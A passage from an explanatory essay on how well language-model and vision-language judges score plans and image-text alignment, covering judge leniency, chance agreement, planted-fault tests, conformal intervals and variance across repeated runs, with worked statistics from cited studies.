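$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

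| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unmet criteria accepted (estimate) | Cost per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.771 | 0.878 | 0.821 | 21% | $0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.744 | 0.911 | 0.819 | 25% | $0.07 |
| o4-mini | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.887 | 12% | $0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.736 | 0.970 | 0.837 | 28% | $0.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.937 | 7% | $0.17 |

The estimates in the fifth column are calculated from the other published figures, which imply that the plans met about 44 percent of the criteria. All five judges were lenient, to very different degrees. For a plan that met 44 percent of its criteria, GPT-5 would give a score of about 46 percent and GPT-5-mini about 58 percent.

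Huang and colleagues chose o4-mini as their judge, and its answers matched the final human ones 89.6 percent of the time. The first two annotators matched the final answers about 94 percent of the time on average. This is a fairer comparison than their 88.4 percent agreement with each other, because each question has only two answers and the third annotator therefore always sided with one of them. The 94 percent is inflated, since the annotators' own answers helped decide the final ones, but o4-mini probably still did somewhat worse than a careful person would.

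The same method would make missing steps hard to overlook in a recipe. If the judge correctly answered one question about each of nine essential steps, a recipe with only two of them would score about 22. However, someone would have to write the questions for every goal, and the judge would no longer be reference-free. The questions also mostly check whether a plan mentions something, so a research plan could pass with a measure of usefulness that nobody could compute, and a recipe could pass with a baking step at the wrong temperature.

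AdaPlanBench tries to assess directly whether a plan would work. Three judges score each plan from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions. The four main ones are whether the tools are likely to be in the home, whether using them as planned would have the intended physical effect, whether the plan would accomplish the task if every step succeeded, and whether it is safe. A plan passes if the judges' average score is at least 4 on every dimension.

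Eight annotators with PhD-level training scored 240 final plans to check the judges. More than 80 percent of the human scores were within one point of the judges' average. Human and judge scores matched exactly in at least 60 percent of cases on six of the eight dimensions. The rate was lower for physical plausibility and effectiveness, the dimensions that depend most on whether the plan would work.

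Even the better agreement may partly reflect chance, because most scores were high. Across the ten tested models, the judges' average scores were 4.69 for tool availability and 4.56 for safety. If a person and a judge each gave 5s to a random 80 percent of plans and 4s to the rest, their scores would match 68 percent of the time and never differ by more than one point. The study reports no statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Only one person rated each plan, so it is also unknown how well people would have agreed with each other.

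Liu and colleagues also report that the three judges differed little, with an average standard deviation below 0.30 on every dimension. However, they calculated this from each judge's average score for each model. Two judges could disagree about every plan and still have the same average, so the figure is weak evidence that they agreed on individual plans.

The weak agreement on plausibility and effectiveness matters because many of the results depend on these scores. Gemini-3.1-Pro found a plan that satisfied all the user's and the household's constraints in 91 percent of tasks, but only 35 percent of tasks ended with a plan that also passed the rubric. Its plans averaged 4.26 for physical plausibility and 4.06 for effectiveness, close to the cutoff. A plan that gets a 4 from all three judges would fail if one of them lowered the score to a 3.

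### When nearly every plan gets top marks

A judge can also fail by giving nearly every competent plan the same score. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), three systems wrote math and science lessons for secondary schools. One used a single simple prompt, another passed the work along a chain of specialized agents, and the third had several agents draft lessons and discuss them. A model judge scored 120 lessons on four criteria from an established rubric for school courses. It gave every lesson full marks for alignment with the learning goals and for active learning. The systems' average totals ranged only from 9.9 to 10.6 out of 11.

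Twenty teachers reviewed 30 of the lessons and described clear differences in their written comments, almost none of which showed up in the judge's scores. They praised the discussion system for its creativity and for including worksheets. They found that handouts from the simple prompt needed a lot of editing and that the timing was off in places.

The teachers' own scores didn't show it clearly either. On the same rubric, the teachers gave the discussion system an average of 10.05, the simple prompt 9.55 and the chain of agents 9.05. Their agreement was no better than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of −0.016. The rubric was therefore at least part of the problem, and a better judge model would not have fixed it. The teachers' comments are an imperfect standard because the researchers chose which themes to draw from them, but they suggest more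 useful criteria. For example, it is easier to check whether a lesson includes a print-ready worksheet than whether it supports active learning.

Scores for everyday plans have the same problem. *Enhance Multimodal Consistency and Coherence for Text-Image Plan Generation* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score text plans for tasks from the how-to sites Instructables and wikiHow. On the cooking tasks from Instructables, GPT-4o's ordinary plans averaged 4.90 out of 5 for correctness, and plans from the paper's new system averaged 4.93. The judge could recognize bad plans, and gave 1.33 to a method that generated pictures first and then described them as steps. But a gap of 0.03 near the top of the scale is too small to separate two good systems. Three of the paper's co-authors also compared the two systems on 50 tasks and found the new system's text only slightly better.

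The same study scored TIP, built on GPT-4o, at 3.78 for correctness on the cooking tasks, far below GPT-4o's ordinary plans. In the MMPlanner tests, however, GPT-3.5 rated TIP slightly above ordinary GPT-3.5 plans. The tasks, the underlying models and perhaps the implementations differed, so the conflicting results don't necessarily mean that one judge was wrong. Still, a system's rank under one judge may not hold under another.

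Judges can agree on the order of answers and still differ in strictness. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-V*, tested this on questions about urban planning maps, which is a different kind of planning from writing steps. Three graduate students answered 40 questions, and four models graded the same answers:

| Judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o | 67.1% |
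| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% |

The rank correlation between every pair of judges was above 0.75, but with a pass mark of 65 percent, the students' average would pass with two judges and fail with the other two. The judges also had reference answers with the key points marked, which narrowed the gap between lenient and strict judges. Adding too many criteria made the scores less stable and less like the experts'. Agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can make the same mistakes.

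### Plans that a program can check

Some plans don't need a judge. In a formal planning problem, each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which it adds to or deletes from the state of the world. The planning domain definition language (PDDL) is a standard notation for such rules. If $s_{t-1}$ is the set of facts that are true before action $a_t$, a program checks that

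$$\text{pre}(a_t) \subseteq s_{t-1}$$

and then updates the facts:

$$s_t = \big(s_{t-1} \setminus \text{del}(a_t)\big) \cup \text{add}(a_t)$$

The plan is valid if every action passes the check and the final state includes the goal. Suppose block A sits on block B, and the goal is to have B on A. A valid plan is to lift A off B, put A on the table, pick up B and place it on A. If the second step is missing, the program rejects the plan at "pick up B", however well the plan is written, because the hand is still holding A.

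Formal problems can also show how well a model checks plans, because the right answer is known. Karthik Valmeekam, Matthew Marquez and Subbarao Kambhampati tested GPT-4 this way in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023). GPT-4 wrote plans for 100 block-stacking problems, checked them and revised the ones it rejected. Of the final plans, 55 were valid, and GPT-4 had accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. When a program checked the plans instead and returned the errors to GPT-4, 88 of the final plans were valid.

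GPT-4 is now an old model, so its record is a poor guide to how current judges perform. In the Idea2Plan test, GPT-5 accepted only about 7 percent of unmet criteria, but the tasks are very different. Checking whether a research plan mentions a measure takes careful reading, while checking a block-stacking plan requires tracking every block after every move. Judging a bread recipe takes some of both, since the judge has to notice if the recipe says to slice the loaf while the dough is still in the fridge.

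A program is only as reliable as its rules, and it is hard to write rules for interpreting ordinary language. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) used a program to check whether AI agents, which are models that act in an environment over many steps, carried out the steps of their written plans in order. The program had to match phrases in the plan to the agent's actions. On 100 runs, its kappa with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34. The annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.35, and a program can't settle whether an agent followed a loosely worded plan if people can't agree on it.

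### Do plan scores predict success?

Oota and colleagues also compared plan scores with what happened afterwards. Their agents worked in ALFWorld, a simulated home with tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere else. Gemma-4-26B scored each plan from 0 to 3 for how well it suited the task and the environment, and the simulation recorded whether the agent succeeded. The agents worked in five ways:

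- **Fixed plan:** the agent follows its plan without changing it.
- **Revised plan:** it updates the remaining steps after each one.
- **Subgoals:** it divides the task into parts and delegates them.
- **Search:** it writes several plans, carries out each one and selects the best attempt.
- **Plan as advice:** it writes a plan but then chooses one action at a time and can ignore the plan.

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plan score | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success | Qwen3.6-35B, plan score | Qwen3.6-35B, success |
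|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 2.75 | 55% | 2.44 | 56% |
| Revised plan | 2.84 | 64% | 2.66 | 68% |
| Subgoals | 2.72 | 85% | 2.82 | 74% |
| Search | 2.53 | 91% | 1.94 | 79% |
| Plan as advice | 2.84 | 48% | 2.76 | 54% |

For both models, the method with the lowest-rated plans succeeded most often. This comparison is an unfair test of the judge, because search gets several attempts at each task and can succeed despite some bad plans. A better test is whether higher-rated plans succeed more often when the method stays the same. The study reports 20 such correlations, one for each method, model and random seed, and they range from −0.06 to 0.18. With 134 tasks in each, a correlation typically varies by about 0.09 by chance, so even the highest could be luck.

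One possible reason is that the agents didn't follow their plans. When the plan was only advice, the checking program found that agents followed its steps in order in just 22 to 27 percent of ALFWorld runs, though this figure is rough because the program agreed only modestly with people. But the correlations were no higher (−0.03 to 0.10) for agents with a fixed plan that they couldn't revise, though these agents ran out of time before finishing the plan in more than 40 percent of tasks.

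The scores also left little room to distinguish between plans, since most averages were above 2.4 out of 3. The judge had no information about which cupboard held the mug, and a plan that is as good as the others may still fail because it searches the cupboards in an unlucky order.

Scores can be useful even when their correlation with success is low. Suppose a judge gives 90 percent of plans a 3 and the rest a 2, and 60 percent of the 3s succeed but only 30 percent of the 2s. The correlation between score and success would be just 0.18, yet rewriting the plans that scored 2 could be well worth the effort. Most of the correlations in the study were much closer to zero, so there is little sign that its judge was even this useful.

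The result may not carry over to recipes. People probably follow recipes more closely than these agents followed their plans, so plan quality would affect the outcome more. Tabassum and colleagues had people compare plans by looking at them, without trying them out. A direct test of T-PlanScore would have people cook from high-scoring and low-scoring plans and compare how often they make the intended dish.

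## How well do vision-language models score image-text alignment?

Tabassum and colleagues compared CA-Score with human ratings, but did not do so for T-PlanScore. Fourteen people rated 30 pictures, each shown next to the step it should illustrate, from 1 (irrelevant to both the step and the goal) to 5 (a perfect match). The raters considered the action, the state of the objects and the overall goal. Ten pictures came from the datasets, ten from MMPlanner and ten from TIP, the earlier illustrated-plan system.

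CA-Score, with MiniGPT-4 as the judge, had a rank correlation (Spearman's rho) of 0.57 with the human ratings. CLIPScore had 0.37, and the raters agreed with one another at 0.67. On these 30 pictures, CA-Score did better than CLIPScore and nearly as well as a person, but the sample is too small to establish that either result holds generally.

### What 30 pictures can show

A correlation from a small sample can be far from the value that a large sample would give. Fisher's transformation provides a rough 95 percent interval. It converts a correlation *r* into a number *z* whose margin of error depends only on the number of items *n*:

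$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For CA-Score, *z* is 0.65 with a margin of 0.38. Converting both ends back gives an interval from 0.26 to 0.77. The interval for CLIPScore runs from 0.01 to 0.64. (The method assumes an ordinary correlation, so it is only approximate for rho.)

The large overlap between the two intervals doesn't settle which measure is better, because both measures scored the same pictures and an odd human rating for one picture can hurt both. A paired test accounts for this, but it requires the correlation between CA-Score and CLIPScore, which the paper doesn't report. By a standard formula for two correlations that share a variable, the gap of 0.20 is 0.9 standard errors if the two measures are uncorrelated, 1.2 if they correlate at 0.5, and 1.9 if they correlate at 0.8. CA-Score's lead would therefore reach the usual threshold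 for statistical significance, 1.96, only if the two measures correlated above 0.8.

The comparison with people is also uncertain, because Tabassum and colleagues don't state whether they used the 420 individual ratings or the average rating of each picture. With individual ratings, 0.57 against 0.67 is a fair comparison. If they used averages, the human figure should be higher, because an average of many ratings is much steadier than one person's rating. If two raters typically agree at 0.67, one rater would agree with the average of the other thirteen at about 0.80, well above CA-Score's 0.57.

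A further problem appears in the averages for each source of pictures:

| Source | People (1 to 5) | CA-Score | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 4.19 | 86 | 77.16 |
| MMPlanner | 4.19 | 85 | 79.19 |
| TIP | 2.51 | 58 | 76.00 |

People and CA-Score both rated TIP's pictures far below the rest, while CLIPScore hardly separated the three sources. The gap between TIP and the other two sources could by itself produce most of the correlation between CA-Score and people's ratings. If people and the judge both put all ten TIP pictures at the bottom, and the judge ordered the rest at random, rho would still average 0.67. The real ratings probably overlap more than that, which would lower rho, but a judge could plausibly reach 0.57 even if it couldn't tell a good MMPlanner picture from a mediocre one.

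The systems also differed more in this sample than they usually do. MMPlanner led TIP by 27 points on these pictures, but by only 6 to 10 points when the same judge scored the full test sets. The lead on the full sets depends on the dataset and on which of the paper's tables one uses. MMPlanner's average on WikiPlan, for example, is 69.23 in one table and 77.44 in another. A sample with unusually large differences tends to give a higher correlation than ordinary pictures would.

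Correlations within each group of ten pictures would show whether CA-Score can rank pictures from the same system, but ten is too few for a reliable estimate. Even a correlation of 0.57 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.88.

The score also depends on which model is the judge. When Tabassum and colleagues replaced MiniGPT-4 with LLaVA as the judge, the average scores of all four systems fell by 12 to 16 points. MMPlanner still ranked first, but the average for its recipe pictures fell from 77 to 63.

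### The same judge on complex scenes

Huang and colleagues ran larger tests in which three crowd workers rated each of about 300 images from six generators. With nearly the same prompts, MiniGPT-4's rho on complex scenes was only 0.146. Its rough 95 percent interval, 0.03 to 0.26, barely overlaps CA-Score's, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The averages again help explain this. On complex scenes, people's average ratings of the six generators ranged from 75 to 87 out of 100, while MiniGPT-4's ranged only from 80.75 to 80.95, so it gave every generator nearly the same score. TIP's pictures may have had more obvious faults, such as a block of cheese, with no dough, for step 7 of the bread recipe. Human ratings in the CA-Score study also varied more between sources, from the equivalent of 50 to 84 out of 100.

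CA-Score's own study is relevant for comparing a weak system with a strong one, since the judge detected that difference. Choosing among MMPlanner's 20 candidate pictures for a step would require MiniGPT-4 to detect small differences, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to how well it would do there.

### Detectors, questions and GPT-4V

Huang and colleagues also built specialized measures, which often beat a general judge in 2023 and 2024. One uses an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds. For "a girl on the left of a horse", the program checks that the center of the girl's box is further left than the center of the horse's, that the centers are further apart horizontally than vertically, and that the boxes hardly overlap. For "a girl in front of a horse", it estimates how far away each object is and requires the boxes to overlap substantially.

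The score for number gives each object half its points for appearing in the image and half for having the right count. If the text is "one pear and three knives" and the image shows one pear and two knives, the score is 0.75.

Such rules are easy to inspect but can be brittle. The rule for "in front of" requires the two boxes' overlap to exceed half of their combined area. An image of a small girl standing directly in front of a large horse could fail because her box covers only a quarter of the horse's.

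For color, shape and texture, Huang and colleagues had a model called BLIP answer the separate questions about each object. The table compares the best specialized measure for each kind of text with GPT-4V, which scored the images without describing them first. The figures are correlations (rho) with human ratings.

| Kind of text | Best specialized measure | Its rho | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | Separate questions | 0.80 | 0.65 |
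| Shape | Separate questions | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Texture | Separate questions | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Position | Detector | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Depth | Detector | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Number | Detector | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Interactions | CLIPScore | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Complex scenes | Average of all three | 0.39 | 0.59 |

GPT-4V did worse wherever a program could reduce the text to objects, properties and places, although its deficit on shape is small enough to be due to chance. It did clearly better on interactions and complex scenes. A recipe step such as mixing butter into flour is more like these than like "a red car", so a general judge was a reasonable choice for CA-Score. MiniGPT-4 was a poor choice of model, since its rho on interactions was 0.21, below CLIPScore's 0.32. GPT-4V is now several generations old, so the table shows how early judges performed.

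Splitting the text into questions also helped. When BLIP answered a single question about the whole text, its rho was 0.62 for color, 0.32 for shape and 0.58 for texture. With one question per object, the same model reached 0.80, 0.38 and 0.70.

### VQAScore and its relatives

VQAScore assesses the whole text with a single question, such as whether the picture shows a bowl of crumbly flour and butter, and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. Because the model doesn't write a number, it can't default to common scores such as 80 or 85, and ties are rare. VQAScore also has no rubric to define how much partial success is worth. The probability measures how strongly the model favors "Yes", not how much of the step the picture shows. A picture with butter and flour but no mixing might therefore score 0.9 with one model and 0.05 with another, depending on how much the missing mixing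 affects each model's answer.

Other measures break the text into parts. Zhang and Wan (2025), in *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, include TIFA, DSGScore and VQ² among them. In TIFA, a language model turns the text into questions with expected answers, and a second model answers them from the image. The score is the share of correct answers. DSGScore also makes some questions depend on others, so the color of a motorcycle counts only if the image shows one.

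Step 3 of the bread recipe might produce four questions: is there butter, is it in small pieces, is someone mixing, and is the mixture crumbly? A picture of a plain block of butter would pass only the first and score 25 out of 100, and the failed questions would show what is missing. None of the questions covers flour, because the step doesn't mention it. Someone could instead write the questions from MMPlanner's image description, which does include flour, but the score would then measure whether the picture matches that description and would not catch mistakes in it.

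Zhang and Wan argue that agreement with people is not enough to make a measure of image-text alignment trustworthy. They used four image generators to produce images for the same 1,000 captions, with three random seeds, and scored the images. VQAScore ranked the generators in the same order with all three seeds. CLIPScore swapped the bottom two with one seed, and DSGScore swapped the middle two.

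The generators that changed places were nearly tied, although the paper counts these swaps as a serious failure. When CLIPScore reversed their order, their average scores were 25.76 and 25.75. A reader who treated the two as equal would have drawn the same conclusion from all three seeds. The pictures also changed with the seed, so some of the variation in scores may reflect real differences between the pictures.

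In their other test, which is more convincing, they added 1 to every color value in a picture, on a scale of 0 to 255, except those already at 255, and scored the picture again. People can't see this change. For comparison, the last column gives the gap between the best and the worst generator, calculated from the published averages for one seed.

| Measure | Average change | Largest change | Best minus worst generator |
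|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 0.44 | 10.36 | 14.9 |
| CLIPScore | 0.74 | 7.30 | 0.6 |
| DSGScore | 3.09 | 50.00 | 10.4 |

The invisible edit typically changed a single picture's CLIPScore by more than the gap between the best and worst generators. Changes in both directions would largely cancel over 1,000 pictures, but they matter more to someone choosing between two. DSGScore's 50-point jump occurs when a text has only two questions and one answer changes. VQAScore was the steadiest on average, but its score for one picture of a green hot rod sculpture still fell from 43.85 to 33.49.

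A system can also have a higher average score without scoring higher on most captions. With one seed, VQAScore gave PixArt-Sigma an average of 87.16 and Stable Diffusion XL 86.01, a statistically significant difference. Yet PixArt-Sigma scored higher on only 49 percent of captions and Stable Diffusion XL on 50 percent, so PixArt-Sigma's wins must have been larger on average. MMPlanner's lead in average CA-Score could likewise come from fewer very bad pictures or from slightly better pictures throughout, and telling which would require the individual scores.

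### Putting an interval around one score

A correlation describes how well a judge's scores track people's scores across a whole set of pictures. For a single picture with a CA-Score of 60, conformal prediction estimates an interval for the score people would have given, using the judge's past errors on items that people have also scored.

Suppose that a judge and a group of people have both scored 19 pictures from 0 to 100. From smallest to largest, the gaps between their scores are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 16, 18, 21, 24, 30 and 45. For an interval that should contain the human score 90 percent of the time, the rule is to take the gap in position

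$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of failure, here 10 percent, and the brackets mean rounding up. The 18th gap is 30. If the judge gives a new picture 60, the interval is 30 to 90, which on CA-Score's rubric reaches from near failure to better than "minor discrepancies".

If the new picture comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its gap is equally likely to fall in any of 20 positions among theirs. It is therefore no larger than the 18th smallest of the old gaps in 18 cases out of 20. This holds even for a poor judge, whose larger gaps make the intervals wider.

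The guarantee fails if the old pictures show recipes and the new ones show plumbing repairs. It also holds only on average, so an interval method can reach its overall target while covering 95 percent of good pictures and only 70 percent of bad ones.

In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied nine versions of this method to text judges. Most versions train a small model to predict human ratings from the judge's log-probabilities for the ratings 1 to 5, rather than from its score alone, so the width of the interval can vary from item to item. When GPT-4o mini judged news summaries, the intervals from one of the best versions averaged 0.69 points wide for consistency and 2.62 for coherence. The coherence intervals therefore covered about two thirds of the scale's 4-point range on average.

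The middle of the interval can replace the judge's score. For the fluency of the summaries, this cut GPT-4o mini's average error from 1.98 points to 0.49, but rho rose only from 0.22 to 0.33. Since the ranking was still weak, most of the improvement probably comes from learning where people's fluency ratings usually lie. Sheng and colleagues also tested the method on GenAI-Bench, where people had rated how well generated images match their texts, and again found the midpoints more accurate. The method needs enough human scores for calibration. On reasoning tasks with only about 100 calibration items, the same version's intervals contained the human score 84 to 86 percent of the time instead of 90.

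### Intervals for judges of images

In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) extended the method to three vision-language judges. Their main test has 5,717 answers to questions about images, which range from charts to photographs. Each answer has one person's rating from 1 to 5. They used half of the ratings to set the intervals and the other half to check them.

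| Judge | Correlation with people | Exact matches | Average error | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.40 | 32.2% | 1.03 | 3.05 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | 0.30 | 34.2% | 1.01 | 3.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 32.1% | 1.12 | 2.85 |

These intervals are almost useless for a single answer. After rounding to whole ratings, 69 percent of them covered the entire scale from 1 to 5.

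People rated 88.8 percent of the answers 2 or higher, so always guessing "2 to 5", an interval with a width of 3, would be right almost as often as the judges' intervals without looking at any image. The judges' scores carry some information, as the correlations show, but too little to narrow the range much.

The models' confidence did not indicate whether their ratings would match a person's either. Gemini gave a single rating a probability above 0.99 in 83 percent of cases, but its rating matched the person's only 32 percent of the time.

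All three judges also scored the worst answers too high and the best ones too low. They overrated answers that people had rated 1 by 0.89 points (Gemini) to 1.98 points (Phi-4), and underrated answers rated 5 by 0.74 to 1.04 points. Part of this may come from the human ratings. Each answer had only one rater, so some of the 1s were unusually harsh, and a second person would have scored those answers higher.

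Width varied a lot between kinds of image. For LLaVA-Critic, it ranged from 2.08 for questions about aesthetics to 3.50 for infographics, or 52 to 88 percent of the scale. The paper's abstract gives about 40 and 70 percent because it divides by 5, but a scale from 1 to 5 spans 4 points. Answers about AI-generated pictures from the DiffusionDB collection were among the worst cases, with a width of 3.41, a correlation of 0.09 and scores that averaged 1.23 points too high.

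The paper's title refers to cases like questions about charts, where LLaVA-Critic had its highest correlation, 0.51, but a wide interval of 3.08. On questions about Wikipedia images, its correlation was only 0.16, but its interval was narrower, at 2.38. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a judge can order answers well without giving reliable scores. That is plausible, but the interval's width also depends on how much the human ratings vary. If people gave nearly every Wikipedia answer a 3 or a 4, the interval would be narrow even for a judge that guessed. A correlation of 0.51 is also modest, so saying that the judge "can rank" answers is generous.

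Calibrating each group of tasks separately narrowed the rounded intervals from 3.55 to 2.96 for the easy group and widened them from 3.63 to 3.78 for the hard group, where the original intervals had missed more of the human scores. Similarly, a user of CA-Score could keep separate calibration sets for cooking and for repairs.

Polaris, the test closest to image-text alignment, gave a much better result. It has 8,726 image captions, each with a rating averaged over several people. LLaVA-Critic's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.91, matched the rounded ratings 81 percent of the time, and needed an interval of only 0.68 points. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to a well-defined task and cleaner human ratings, but their comparison changes both at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

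The choice of judge also mattered. Phi-4 has twice as many parameters as LLaVA-Critic, but its scores on the same captions had a correlation of just 0.13 with human judgments. Unlike Phi-4, LLaVA-Critic was trained specifically to judge images and text. Photo captions are also easier to judge than recipe steps, because a caption describes what is in the picture, while a step can depend on flour added to the bowl two steps earlier.

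### Errors that stronger judges miss

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested four stronger models by planting errors in pictures. They took 750 texts from existing benchmarks and had Gemini 3 Pro Image draw a good picture for each, then edit the picture to introduce one fault. The faults included a wrong color, a missing object, a shadow pointing toward the light and a sign reading "COEFEE". Human reviewers checked every edit and kept about 1,840 that were subtle but should clearly lower the score. They set aside another 519 as harmless because the edited picture still fit the text.

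The table shows how often each judge missed the planted fault. For single scores, a miss means the score stayed the same despite the fault. For pairs, it means the judge didn't pick the good picture as the only winner. For scoring with a reference, it means the faulty picture got full marks when shown with the good one.

| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
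| One score, plain prompt | 46.2% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 54.8% |
| One score, with a rubric | 46.2% | 52.3% | 56.3% | 54.2% |
| A score per criterion | 33.0% | 34.0% | 42.2% | 46.5% |
| Pair, plain prompt | 31.5% | 31.8% | 36.1% | 32.8% |
| Pair, per criterion | 17.7% | 24.4% | 23.6% | 25.9% |
| Score with a reference | 21.7% | 30.0% | 27.9% | 27.8% |

CA-Score is closest to the second row, with one picture, one score and a general rubric. In that setting, these judges missed about half of the faults, and the rubric made little difference. Gemini's lead may be partly due to the test's design, since Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the edit instructions.

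Scoring each criterion separately may not make GPT-5.4 better at detecting faults, because its scores change more often after both harmful and harmless edits. With the plain prompt, its score stayed the same for 62.7 percent of harmless edits and 53.6 percent of harmful ones. With separate criteria, both figures fell by about 20 points, to 43.0 and 34.0 percent. Khan and colleagues count a fault as missed only if every relevant criterion keeps its score, so a judge with several criteria has more chances to change one for reasons unrelated to the fault. A change in the wrong direction also counts as a detection. The true rate of missed faults for single scores is therefore probably higher than the table suggests.

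The results for pairs are stronger evidence, because the judge has to pick the right picture. Judges that compared the pictures criterion by criterion found the better one about three quarters of the time or more. But when the pictures differed only by a harmless edit, so that neither was better, the judges rated them equal in only 11 to 19 percent of cases. This does little harm when someone needs one picture out of 20 and either would do, but it would make two equally good systems look different in quality.

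Violations of physics and common sense were the hardest faults to detect with either single scores or pairwise comparisons. They included ice that hasn't melted when the text says it has, and other objects in the wrong state after a process. CA-Score is designed to check for this kind of fault, such as flour that is still powdery after the mixing step. Clashing styles and cluttered or unfinished scenes were the easiest to detect. Judges sometimes described a fault in their explanation but left the score unchanged, so reading the explanations catches a few of the faults that the scores miss.

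More reasoning didn't reliably help the judges. When they scored pictures criterion by criterion with a rubric, they did best at a medium reasoning setting and worse at the highest. Changing the reference picture helped. The first references were identical to the faulty pictures except for the fault. When Khan and colleagues replaced them with a different correct picture of the same text, Gemini's misses fell from 21.7 to 16.5 percent and Qwen's from 27.8 to 17.3 percent. This may be because judges can overlook a single difference between two nearly identical pictures.

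These rates are for faults that the reviewers chose because they were subtle, so a judge wouldn't necessarily miss half of all bad pictures. A block of butter in place of a bowl of dough is a much bigger error than most of those in the test. Stronger models have come out since and may miss fewer. Khan and colleagues have published their pictures and code, so anyone can test a newer judge on the same faults before using it.

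## Does a judge give the same score again?

Suppose CA-Score gives 80 to a picture of flour and butter. The score should stay at 80 if someone runs the prompt again, lists the rubric's anchors in another order, or uses another capable model, because the picture hasn't changed. In practice, all three can change the score. Averaging several runs reduces random variation, but it can't remove a bias that is present in every run.

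### Running the same prompt again

At a temperature above 0, the random draw of tokens can produce an 80 on one run and a 60 on the next.

A judge can give the same input different scores even at a temperature of 0, where the software always takes the most likely token. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Graphics processors split a model's long sums into parts, and the split can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If scores of 80 and 85 are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can determine which one the judge gives. Providers may also update a model without changing its name.

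For T2I-CompBench++, Huang and colleagues had two judges score the same 50 images five times. The images came from texts about colored objects.

| Judge | Temperature | Average standard deviation per image | Average over all images, lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 1.0 | 7.3 | 67.6 and 70.8 |
| ShareGPT4V | 0.2 | 6.9 | 69.6 and 72.7 |

The standard deviation is roughly how far one run's score lies from the image's own average, so an image that averages 75 would often get 68 or 82. The average over all 50 images moved by only about 3 points. (The paper's text puts the range for ShareGPT4V at 2.7 points, but the run averages in its table differ by 3.1.)

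ShareGPT4V's scores varied almost as much as GPT-4V's, despite its much lower temperature. The rule for combining scores may be part of the reason. For colors, the program multiplies the objects' scores, so a drop from 100 to 75 for one object lowers the overall score by a quarter.

A standard deviation of 7.3 points matters most when someone compares single pictures. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 7.3 × √2, or about 10 points. If one picture deserves 5 points more than another and the errors follow a bell curve, scoring each once will put them in the wrong order 31 percent of the time. Picking the best of many pictures is riskier still, because if 20 pictures all deserve 70, the highest of their scores will average about 84.

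### Why averages are steadier

When errors are independent, their variances add. The sum of *k* runs therefore has a variance of *kσ*², where *σ* is the standard deviation of one run. Dividing the sum by *k* divides its variance by *k*², which gives

$$\text{SD of the average} = \sqrt{\frac{k\sigma^2}{k^2}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Averaging five runs cuts the standard deviation from 7.3 points to about 3.3. The two pictures that differ by 5 points would then end up in the wrong order 14 percent of the time, and the highest score among the 20 equal candidates would average 76. Each further run helps less, and reaching a standard deviation of 1 point takes 54 runs.

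The same formula explains why the average over 50 images changed little. Independent errors of 7.3 points per image would make the average vary by 7.3/√50, or about 1 point, which is close to the standard deviation of 1.2 in the five published averages for both judges. A steady average therefore mostly reflects the number of images, and a judge can have one even if its scores for individual images are quite erratic.

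No number of runs removes an error that every run shares. If a judge scores a picture 15 points too high on average, its typical error is

$$\sqrt{15^2 + \frac{7.3^2}{k}}$$

This is 16.7 points with one run and 15.4 with five, and it never falls below 15.

Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024), in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, tested whether averaging a judge's repeated scores brings them closer to GPT-4 Turbo's. Five judges rated answers from 1 to 5 for harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, with 1,000 items for each. Averaging five scores raised GPT-3.5's mean correlation with GPT-4 Turbo from 0.48 to 0.54. For Tulu 2, a small open model, it rose from 0.23 to 0.33. Mistral, which was the most consistent with itself, gained only 0.02. Zephyr gained only 0.03, though its scores varied a lot and should have gained more. Because the comparison was with another model,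 the test doesn't show that the averages were closer to people's ratings.

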